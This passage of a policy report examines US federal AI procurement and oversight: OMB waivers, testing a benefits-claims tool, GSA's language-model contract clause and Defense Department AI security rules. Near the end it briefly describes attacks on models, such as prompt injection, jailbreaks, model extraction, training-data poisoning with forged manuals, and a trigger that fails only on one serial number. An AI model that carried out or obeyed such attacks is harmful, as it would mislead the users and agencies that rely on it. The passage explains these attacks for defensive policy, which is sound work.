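Only the chief AI officer can waive a practice, and the officer cannot delegate that power. The officer must find in writing, after a risk assessment of the particular system, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. These rules limit waivers, but the officer who grants them is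 also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

The Department of Homeland Security went further in an October 2026 update to its directive. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions on certain uses, and that this alarmed experts. A department's directive cannot relax OMB's rules, so waiving a minimum practice should still require the written finding, but those rules do not protect prohibitions that exist only in the directive.

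### Testing a model for disability claims

Suppose an agency wants to buy a tool that reads a claimant's medical records and recommends approval, denial or a request for more evidence. An examiner makes the final decision. Deciding benefit claims is on OMB's list, so the agency has to presume the tool is high-impact. The numbers in this example are invented.

The agency starts by choosing 1,000 closed claims that fall under the current rules. They should include the handwritten notes, missing pages and rare conditions that examiners see. Some of the original decisions were mistakes, so the agency asks a panel of experienced adjudicators to decide every claim again, without seeing the original decision or the tool's recommendation.

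These files contain health records, another reason to keep them from the vendor. According to HSToday's *Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies need more guidance from OMB on protecting sensitive data when they use AI. The agency could run the tool on its own network, which M-25-22 asks agencies to consider for testing before an award.

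The agency then needs a standard for judging the tool. The natural choice is the error rate of examiners working without it, because the impact assessment must compare the AI with the existing process. The agency should set the standard before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the tool achieves. Suppose the panel finds that 400 of the 1,000 claimants were eligible, and the agency counts how many of those 400 the examiners and the tool would each have turned down.

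| Eligible claimants | Wrong denials by examiners | Wrong denials recommended by the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 24 (6%) | 20 (5%) |
| 50 with mainly psychiatric conditions | 3 (6%) | 10 (20%) |
| 350 with other conditions | 21 (6%) | 10 (3%) |

Overall, the tool does slightly better than the examiners, but it wrongly recommends denial for one in five eligible claimants with psychiatric conditions. Because the sample is only 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, but even the low end is well above the examiners' 6%. The agency could test more of these claims, ask the vendor to fix the problem, or use the tool only for other conditions. It would also have to check the 600 ineligible claimants for wrong approvals, which cost public money.

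The agency can run two further tests without seeing the model's code. It can change one irrelevant detail in a file, such as the claimant's sex, and see whether the recommendation changes. It can also give the same files to examiners with and without the tool's recommendations. If examiners who see a wrong recommendation usually accept it, having a person make the final decision protects claimants much less than it appears to.

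Under M-25-21, the agency cannot deploy the tool until it has tested the tool, completed the impact assessment and had an official accept the risk. The tool also needs an authorization to operate. But a 20% error rate for one group does not automatically stop deployment. The official could decide the benefits are worth the risk and sign, or the agency could begin with a pilot. The memorandum requires an agency to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices, or whose risks it cannot properly mitigate, but the agency itself judges whether the mitigation is good enough. A written standard set in advance would make the result for psychiatric claims much harder to explain away.

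### GSA's model tests and the Grok purchase

Agencies can base some of their evaluations on work GSA has already done. GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several companies. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that the agency had developed its own red-teaming method, with several performance measures and standards for evaluating harm. GSA was studying how well models withstand attacks and how readily they produce hate speech. It had also set up a safety team and a process for approving "families" of models. Approving a family saves work when a developer releases frequent updates, but GSA may not have tested the version an agency uses. Its tests can still help an agency rule out a poor model before paying for its own trial.

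The handling of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that these tests may have little effect on purchasing. FedScoop reported that GSA made a deal in 2025 that let agencies buy Grok while the model was missing from USAi. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Google were available both through GSA's purchasing deals and on the platform. Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributed Grok's absence to continuing internal safety tests. Lawmakers and advocacy groups had already objected to the government's interest in Grok because of its antisemitic and offensive outputs. GSA had earlier told FedScoop that a model's absence from the platform did not mean that GSA had excluded it or made a final decision.

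Grok was still missing from USAi in early 2026, largely because of safety concerns, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) also reported that GSA officials had been told to put xAI's logo on the site, so it displayed the logo even though employees couldn't use Grok there. GSA does not appear to have published Grok's test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a fixed standard or how it compared with the models GSA approved.

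The deal could go ahead because purchasing and USAi approval are separate decisions. A GSA deal gives agencies a price and a way to buy, but each agency is still responsible for testing its own high-impact uses. Few civilian agencies seem to have taken up the offer. A news report republished by MyJoyOnline found only three references to Grok in the part of the federal AI inventories that covers more specialised applications. All three were for limited tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. OpenAI and Microsoft together accounted for 140 uses. The inventories leave out the Department of Defense, which has a $200 million deal with xAI and announced that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil.

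### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST set out AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme of tests on blind data, in a plan dated July 24, 2026. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment and supplies common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). Companies learn how their models compare with others on the same data, according to NIST's announcement.

M-25-22 asks each agency to test models on its own hidden data. AITE does this centrally, and a central programme can use better data and score more carefully. But its range is narrow so far. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes three initial tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, with more to follow. An emergency service choosing a model to interpret photographs might learn something useful from the public safety task, but the disability agency would not find a test of medical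 records or benefit rules.

The agency could build its own test for that purpose with NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework. The draft framework sets out a four-stage method, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), and the comment period closed on October 6. The agency would still have to supply the claims, the adjudicators and the standard.

### How many agencies complied

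Most of the evidence on compliance comes from agencies' own inventories of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to submit inventories by December 22, 2025, covering uses at every stage from development to retirement. The Department of Defense and intelligence agencies were exempt. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive (2026).

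By AI Analytics' count in *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies described pre-deployment testing as established for only 45 of the 445 uses, or about 10%. Some of the other 400 may also have been tested, since agencies answered in their own words, some left the field blank, and AI Analytics sorted the answers into categories. The inventories were also due more than three months before the compliance deadline, and most AI uses overall were still in pre-deployment or pilot phases, FedScoop reported. Even so, the public record confirms testing for only a small minority of the uses that OMB considers most serious.

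Agencies had reported more progress on some safeguards under the Biden administration's rules. By December 2024, they had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses that could affect rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. That figure covers a different safeguard and category of AI, so it does not prove that testing declined. Agencies showed signs of difficulty with the new rules well before the deadline. They were supposed to publish compliance plans by September 30, 2025, but FedScoop could find only about 20, which described persistent barriers and uneven progress on high-impact uses.

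At the April 3, 2026 deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reported that the Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency had complied. Others were still working on the requirements, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that several Justice Department components had not completed their required assessments but described the work as in progress. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the department's inventory made it very hard to tell who was auditing or stress-testing its AI.

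Some agencies exempted AI products from the minimum practices by reclassifying them as not high-impact. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy did this for two products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. Classification depends on how a product is used. The change is defensible if staff use Copilot to summarise meetings and draft emails, but a manager could also use it to help decide whom to dismiss. The department would need to watch for such uses or forbid them.

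The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. This is surprising for the Small Business Administration, because it backs loans and OMB's list includes decisions on federal loans. The agency may not use AI for those decisions, or it may read "a principal basis" narrowly. An outsider can't tell which from an inventory with no high-impact entries. Waivers are hard to count because each agency publishes its own and no government-wide total appears to be available.

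Independent audits could settle some of these questions, but GAO's recent work has focused on other problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) recommended that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. That would help with testing too, since one agency's test cases or contract terms could save another months of work. In testimony on Veterans Affairs, GAO described longstanding problems in managing IT projects, which raised questions about whether the department's systems do what it intends. Veterans Affairs reported that it met the April deadline, and it has almost half of all the high-impact uses in the inventories, so auditors would learn more about compliance from its test records than from any other single agency's.

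## The GSA clause for language models and its flow-down to suppliers

Since October 2026, a GSA contract clause has given agencies some of the rights that OMB's memoranda left them to negotiate, including time to try a replacement model before the old one is withdrawn. The clause is 552.239-7001 in the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), which supplements the FAR. It protects government data that a language model processes, lets the government test the model, and requires the prime contractor to pass these duties to some of its suppliers. GSA published two drafts before deciding which suppliers to include.

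### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA published the first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, for the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of GSA contracts from which agencies across the government can order. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone into every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States, and it used one term, "service provider", for the various companies behind a model. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the draft in the context of the Department of Defense's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its model. Industry objected, and GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and postponed adding the clause to the schedule, according to GovWin's *GSA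 Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

The second draft appeared in the Federal Register on June 17 as a non-binding request for comments (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It narrowed the clause from AI in general to language models that process government data. It also replaced the rule on American systems with a preference for US entities, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors could use foreign components that brought no risk of foreign control (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). This change was sensible because almost all software contains some code written abroad, and a ban based on where people wrote it would exclude many harmless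 components.

Comments closed on August 3. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA received more than 75 comments and released the final text at the end of September. The clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule in a November 6 update.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a standing departure from its published regulations that lets it act before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers use the new text at once and requires them to use it from a listed date until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. They may add it to an existing contract, but only with "appropriate consideration", which means giving the contractor something in return.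 An agency that bought an assistant in 2025 could therefore run it for years without these protections. The deviation covers only GSA's own contracting, so an agency that buys a model through its own contract would have to copy the terms.

### What the clause covers

The final clause applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot, an agentic system or a document tool, in which a language model is "a material feature" and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026). "Government data" includes what officials type or upload and what the model produces in reply.

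GSA's June draft exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The final text expressly covers document and productivity tools, so coverage now depends on how much the language model matters to the product. The clause probably covers a word processor sold on its ability to draft letters, but probably still exempts one that only corrects grammar.

The clause now exempts a contractor's internal use of AI unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The June draft covered contractors that used language models in their government work as well as those that sold them. The exemption spares companies a lot of paperwork, but a consultant who pastes an agency's files into a chatbot while writing a report for the agency would appear to fall outside the clause, even though the files are just as sensitive there. A contracting officer who foresees this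 can bring the consultant's tools under the clause by naming them in the contract.

GSA also had to decide how to handle records of officials' use of a model. Daily counts of an agency's questions contain no claimants' names, but a sudden rise in questions about one kind of fraud could reveal an investigation. The final clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records can meet this definition together even if none does so alone. The definition resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's listening session in July.

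### Which suppliers have to accept the terms

In the March version, "service provider" covered both companies that trained a model and companies that hosted it, although they control different things. The June draft replaced that single category with four roles based on NIST's work: the developer, which builds the model; the system integrator, which fits it into a product; the system operator, which runs it; and the service provider, which supplies it as a service. Each role had its own flow-down clause, numbered 552.239-7001-1 to -4. A company with several roles would have had to accept several clauses, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The terms would have applied throughout the supply chain, including to companies that had no contract with the prime contractor.

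This design would have given each company duties it could carry out, because only a developer can explain how it trained a model and only the operator can control who reads the logs. But one company often does several of these jobs, and a small prime contractor would have had to work out each supplier's roles and then get it to agree to the right clauses.

The prime contractor also had to exercise due diligence in choosing and overseeing suppliers, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It could show this by putting the flow-down clause into its agreement with the supplier or by obtaining an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier meets the requirements. PilieroMazza calls these two options safe harbours.

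An attestation is easier to get than a flow-down clause because a developer can write one statement and give it to every reseller, but it is also weaker. If a supplier breaks a flow-down clause, the prime contractor can sue for breach of contract. An attestation mainly records what was true on the day the supplier signed it, and the supplier could change the model or its data practices the next month. A well-drafted attestation would include a promise to report such changes, but that would make it close to a contract term, and a supplier that refused the clause might refuse the attestation too.

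GSA removed the four roles from the final clause. Flow-down now depends on what a supplier does with government data. According to Wiley, a "subcontractor" is a firm that supplies the prime contractor or another subcontractor in connection with the contract and that "processes, transmits, or handles" the data. The prime contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model that processes the data. Nvidia had argued for this in its comments, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

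The prime contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and it demonstrates compliance through flow-downs, attestations and records of its due diligence. Wiley lists all three and treats the flow-down as mandatory, so a prime contractor would be unwise to rely on attestations alone, which the June draft would have allowed.

GSA does not require the prime contractor to pass on the requirements about foreign ownership or control for fully open models, meaning those whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public, or for other open-source components. A model does not qualify if its developer publishes only the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outsiders can check published training data for signs of tampering, but a deliberately planted weakness is very hard to find from the weights alone.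 Most leading open models come without their training data, so the exception will apply to few of the products that agencies are likely to want.

### Notice of changes and time to test

The June draft required a prime contractor to report known non-compliance within 72 hours and to give 30 days' notice before a planned material change to the model. If the contractor discovered that a change had weakened the model's safeguards or performance, it then had seven days to report this.

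The final clause keeps the 72-hour limit for material violations and the seven-day limit for changes that materially increase bias, weaken safety guardrails, or make the answers less accurate or truthful. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) says the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects the contractor found.

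The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the problem, which could be months after the change. A contractor that never tests new versions may never have to report anything, so the clause puts a heavier burden on contractors that test every version and find problems sooner. An agency can correct for this by requiring the contractor to run a fixed set of tests after every update, or by running its own.

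When a contractor plans to discontinue or replace a model, the clause requires it to use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the successor while the old model is still running, which is more useful than notice. The agency gets at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, along with the new model's documentation.

These periods shrink when the contractor doesn't control the old model's retirement. The contractor must then tell the agency within five business days of hearing from the model's provider and use best efforts to supply the successor as soon as it is available. Many integrators will be in this position, because few train their own models. How long their customers have to test depends mostly on how much warning the developer gives.

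### Government tests, refusals and penalties

The government may run automated benchmarks on the product as the contractor has set it up for officials, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this. The agency can therefore test the whole system rather than the model alone.

Under the June draft, the government had to disclose its benchmarks only if it took adverse action because of the results, as the law firm Parker Poe (2026) explains. As with the hidden test data in M-25-22, secrecy stops contractors from tuning their products to the questions, but it also means they can't check whether the test was fair. Disclosure after adverse action is a reasonable compromise, because a contractor can see the evidence when the results are used against it. The government would then have to write new questions, since the contractor would know the old ones.

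Fairness is a particular concern because some of the things the government may test for are vague, including bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed testing for bias but told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with its supplier. The clause no longer contains most of the drafts' language about unbiased AI principles, although contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the pared-back version left less opportunity for "political weaponization".

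GSA's June draft limited how far a model could refuse government requests because of company policy. The final clause takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policies, terms of service or click-through agreements, so a prime contractor can't excuse a breach by pointing to its website's terms. But if a developer has not accepted the clause, its terms still bind the integrator that buys from it. If the developer cuts the integrator off for breaking the usage policy, the integrator will lose the model but still owe the agency a working product.

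The government can suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that suspension required a performance problem and would end once it was fixed. The new wording drops both limits. An agency that finds its assistant giving dangerous advice can turn it off immediately, but a contractor has less protection against an official who suspends a product for a poor reason.

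Termination takes longer. Under the June draft, the government had to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also capped what the contractor would owe toward the cost of taking the system out of service (decommissioning). The final clause sets this cap at 25% of the affected order's value, so a contractor that loses an $800,000 order for cause could owe up to $200,000. That is a serious sum for a small firm, but one it can plan for or insure against.

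When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and anything it built from that data for the agency, and document the deletion. Zava notes that the requirement expressly covers the weights of fine-tuned models, search indexes and backups. The list is necessary because an index of claimants' files can still contain their medical details after the contractor deletes the files.

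### A benefits assistant from three companies

Suppose an integrator with 12 employees sells an agency an assistant that answers caseworkers' questions about benefit rules and claimants' files. The assistant uses a large developer's model, which runs in a third company's cloud. The agency orders it through a GSA contract after October 19. The integrator is the prime contractor, so the clause binds it directly. Whether the clause also applies to the developer and the cloud company depends on the technical arrangement.

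In the first arrangement, the cloud company runs its own copy of the model for customers. Caseworkers' questions go to the cloud company and never reach the developer. In the second, the assistant sends each question to the developer's servers, and the cloud company only stores the claimants' files.

| Company | June draft | Final clause, if the cloud company runs the model | Final clause, if the developer runs the model |
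|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Bound as prime contractor | Bound as prime contractor | Bound as prime contractor |
| Developer | Developer's clause, plus others if it also ran the model | Probably not bound, because it handles no government data | Bound through flow-down |
| Cloud company | Operator's or service provider's clause, or both | Bound through flow-down | Unclear, because storing files may not count as deploying or operating a model |

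The developer would have duties in only one of the two arrangements, even though the same model could give the same answers to the same caseworkers in both. This makes sense for confidentiality, since a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it, but less sense for the quality of the answers, because the developer decides how the model behaves wherever it runs.

The difference matters when the developer updates the model. On September 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 in its place. If the assistant had used the older model and the clause had already applied, the integrator would have had until October 7 to tell the agency. That would have left 54 days before the older model retired, enough for a 30-day trial if the integrator could offer the new one promptly.

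During the trial, the agency would test both models on its own questions. It might find that the new one answers more questions correctly overall but often misstates the rule on repaying overpaid benefits. The integrator could try to correct this by changing the assistant's instructions or improving its search of the rulebook. If neither worked, the agency could stop using the assistant for questions about overpayments or ask the integrator to switch to another developer's model. It could not keep the old model, because the developer sets the retirement date. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation service on November 30 as well, so a team that kept its test cases there would have had to move them during the same weeks.

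An update is harder to deal with when the model's name stays the same. Suppose the developer adjusts the model to answer faster, and the developer's tests show that it now makes more mistakes with long documents. The developer should report this up the chain if the clause binds it. Otherwise, the integrator may hear nothing, and its seven days will begin only when it notices the mistakes itself, perhaps after caseworkers complain. Parker Poe sensibly advised contractors to seek notice of model changes from their suppliers, but a firm with 12 employees may not be able to get such notice.

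A record of what the assistant did can help the agency trace such a problem. The clause requires the contractor to provide a summary of which model handled each request and which sources the product retrieved, to the extent the system records them. If wrong answers begin on a particular date, the agency can check whether that was when requests started going to a different model or the assistant started retrieving an outdated rulebook.

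### Can a small seller bind a large developer?

The trade group Business Software Alliance (2026) argued in July that contractors cannot "flow up" terms to the companies that develop the models. A flow-down clause works best when the prime contractor is more powerful than the supplier, as when an aircraft manufacturer buys parts from a workshop. Here a small integrator is the customer of a large developer. If the integrator pays the developer $60,000 a year on standard online terms, a special contract could cost the developer more in lawyers' time than it earns from the account.

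The objection was strong against the June text, which applied the developer's flow-down clause to every developer in the chain. Allowing an attestation made compliance easier, but a developer could refuse to sign that too. The integrator would then have had to find another model or give up the contract. Large integrators would have had an advantage unrelated to the quality of their products, because they buy enough to negotiate.

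A standard clause weakens this objection. A developer can ignore one small integrator that asks for special terms, but if every integrator that sells through GSA needs the same terms, the developer can write one standard addendum and offer it to all of them, as cloud companies already do for data protection law. Some developers also sell to the government through their own GSA contracts, and they will face the same clause as it is added to those contracts. Developers that accept it as prime contractors have less reason to refuse it as suppliers.

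GSA's final text eases the problem mainly by requiring less. A developer that handles no government data is probably outside the clause, and a contractor that can't control its supplier has to show "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts" rather than a result. This is fairer to the integrator, which would otherwise be liable for decisions it could not influence, but worse for the agency. If the integrator asks for early access to a new model, the developer refuses, and the integrator keeps a record of the exchange, everyone may have complied with the clause even though the agency never got its trial.

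The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) made a related complaint that GSA had written the clause for a contractor that owns and runs the model. The complaint is only partly fair to the June draft, which had four roles to account for different companies doing these jobs. But the coalition was right about the duties that remained with the prime contractor. A reseller cannot give 30 days' notice of a change it learns about only ten days ahead. The final clause fixes this for retirements by counting the time for notice from the day the contractor learns of them.

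The Business Software Alliance also objected to the draft's scope and its overlap with FedRAMP. GSA addressed much of the objection about scope by exempting contractors' internal tools. The objection about overlap is valid for security controls, because a cloud company that has already proved to FedRAMP that it restricts access to data gains little from proving it again. But FedRAMP does not cover the clause's terms on accuracy, trial periods and benchmarks. GSA could accept a FedRAMP certification as proof that a company meets the security duties and leave the other duties in place.

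The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the June draft's flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026). An integrator can download such a model without any negotiation, so there may be no agreement to add a clause to. The final definition of a subcontractor largely solves this problem, since a developer that only publishes a model handles none of the government's data. But the integrator still has to handle the foreign-control requirements itself, and it can't get an attestation from a developer it has never dealt with. PSC also asked for a phased introduction, but GSA made the clause mandatory three weeks after releasing the final text.

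Some companies wanted GSA to go further. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government, had called on the agency to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, acknowledged "many improvements" in October but said parts of the clause could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Formal rulemaking will give them another chance to comment, though GSA has not set a date for it.

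Before then, while bidders are still competing, an agency can make up for the developer's absence from the contract by asking each bidder for the developer's written commitment to provide notice of new versions and early access to them. With that commitment, a bidder can offer the agency a real trial period. Bidders who lack it will have to say so before the agency depends on their products.

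## Security requirements for US defence AI suppliers

Like GSA's clause, the US Department of Defense's cybersecurity rules apply to suppliers according to the information they handle. The department wrote the rules to protect material such as drawings and maintenance records, so they cover a company that stores a restricted drawing but may not cover the company that trained an AI model used to read it. In December 2025 Congress ordered the department to protect its AI systems, including their training data and models. Congress wanted the new requirements to build on the existing rules, but seven months later the department suspended the outside assessments that were about to become compulsory under those rules.

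### How the existing rules reach subcontractors

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds defence rules to the FAR. Its clause 252.204-7012 protects "covered defense information", most of which is controlled unclassified information (CUI), material that isn't secret but that the government restricts, such as technical drawings of a vehicle. A contractor that keeps CUI on its own computers must follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, which has 110 security requirements covering areas such as access rights, activity logs and staff training. It must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days for investigators to examine. If it stores CUI with an outside cloud company, the cloud service must meet FedRAMP's moderate baseline or an equivalent standard.

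Contractors must include the clause in every subcontract, at any tier, that will involve this information. Suppose an engine manufacturer sends a restricted drawing to a machine shop, which sends part of it to a metal-coating firm. All three have to follow the 110 requirements, but a firm that sells bolts to the machine shop and never sees the drawing does not.

Clause 252.204-7021 adds a check by requiring the contractor to hold a Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) level and to make sure subcontractors receiving protected information hold the right level.

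| CMMC level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information from an ordinary federal contract | 15 basic safeguards | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 | The company itself or an outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that the most capable attackers are likely to seek | The same 110, plus 24 more | The department, every three years |

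Each year, a senior official at each company must also affirm that the company still complies. A prime contractor can't look up its suppliers' results in the department's database, so it has to ask them for proof.

These requirements depend on companies knowing which information the rules protect. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported complaints that the department marks CUI inconsistently. A manufacturer that receives an unmarked drawing may not realise that the machine shop needs a Level 2 assessment, and the machine shop is even less likely to realise it.

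### The suspension of outside assessments

The department is introducing CMMC in phases. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and lets the department require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 would have made outside assessments compulsory for many contractors from November 10, 2026 (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). In July, the department suspended Phase 2 and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Phase 1 and the duty to protect CUI stayed in force.

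During the pause, the department is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led ones. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, totalling over 10,000 pages. More than half favoured the pause and some reform. Harper reported that the assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and that Davies acknowledged it still had to resolve this. By late October the reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

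Davies also criticised CMMC for checking a company's security at a single point in time. This is a bigger problem for AI, because a company could replace the model in its product several times in the three years between assessments.

### What Congress ordered in December 2025

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defence policy. The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. Three of its sections deal broadly with the security and assessment of the defence department's AI, and another, section 1532, bans certain suppliers by name.

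U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address seven threats. In a model serialization attack, someone hides harmful code in a model file, and the code runs when a user loads the file. Model tampering alters the model itself. Attackers can also use the questions and documents a model receives to plant instructions (prompt injection), get around its safeguards (jailbreaks) or copy its abilities by collecting many answers (model extraction). The last two threats are data leakage and supply chain attacks.

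Section 1512 also calls for standards on testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from corruption and manipulation. It requires a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, on how well the department's existing practices work. The report must cover AI software that staff use without authorization, a risk that supplier contracts can't address because there may be no contract.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defence department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it acquires, and then to amend DFARS "or take other similar action" so that contractors must follow these practices. The threats it names include insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. The framework should extend existing schemes such as CMMC as far as feasible. Its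 strictest requirements, for the highly capable systems that attackers most want, must give protection similar to that of national security systems.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the DFARS change. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section required only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026. The law firm also notes that CMMC began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. An AI framework that took as long would reach contracts in late 2031.

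Section 1533 requires the department to create a cross-functional team, drawn from several parts of the department, to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. The framework will cover models' performance, testing procedures, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The act set a deadline of June 1, 2026, for creating the team and June 1, 2027, for the framework.

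Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the department met the 2026 deadlines, because Sections 1512 and 1513 require it to report to congressional committees but not to publish the reports. A new requirement in DFARS would matter most to suppliers and would be easier to spot, because the department has to publish changes to DFARS.

### What the AI framework adds to ordinary cybersecurity

The existing clauses are mainly meant to stop outsiders from reading protected information. An attacker may be able to corrupt a model without reading any of that information or breaking into a computer.

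Suppose a company trains a model to recommend repairs for military trucks, partly on manuals it finds online. In a data poisoning attack, someone posts forged manuals saying that one brake part never needs inspection, and the company's software collects them. The company could meet all 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 and still sell the Defense Department a model that gives dangerous advice. To prevent this, it would need to record where its training data came from, compare new manuals with trusted ones and investigate contradictions.

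Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring or limits on use. A hostile military could also experiment on its copy in private until it found inputs that made the model fail, then use them against the American version. The existing clauses would protect the weights if they counted as CUI, but the weights of a model developed for the commercial market usually wouldn't.

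Section 1513 covers both cases because it defines the protected technology broadly. The definition includes source code, weights, training data and the methods used to develop the system. It also includes the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy, which is sensible because an attacker who altered that software could make a bad model pass its tests.

Good tests reduce the need for some of these protections but can't replace them. Testers would probably catch a model that gave bad advice about every brake, but they could easily miss one that did so only when a request contained a particular serial number, because they would have no reason to try that number. Section 1533's assessments could show that a model performs well on the cases the department thought to test, while section 1513's security measures would make it harder for someone to plant a failure outside those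 cases.

The case for security requirements is stronger because the department buys so much AI from commercial companies. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* relays experts' warnings that building commercial AI into military systems gives adversaries more vulnerabilities to exploit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocated for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the section's requirements would encourage vendors to prioritise security from the design stage. This is plausible for developers that earn a lot from defence, though others might prefer to give up the sales.

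### Reaching a developer that sees no protected documents

An integrator selling the department the truck repair assistant might download a developer's model and run it on a cloud company's servers, which would also hold the department's restricted maintenance records. The developer would never receive the records or the mechanics' questions.

| Company | Existing DFARS clauses and CMMC | Section 1513 |
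|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Bound as prime contractor | Covered |
| Cloud company | Must meet the FedRAMP standard, because it stores CUI | Not covered directly |
| Developer | Probably not bound, because it receives no protected information | Not covered directly |

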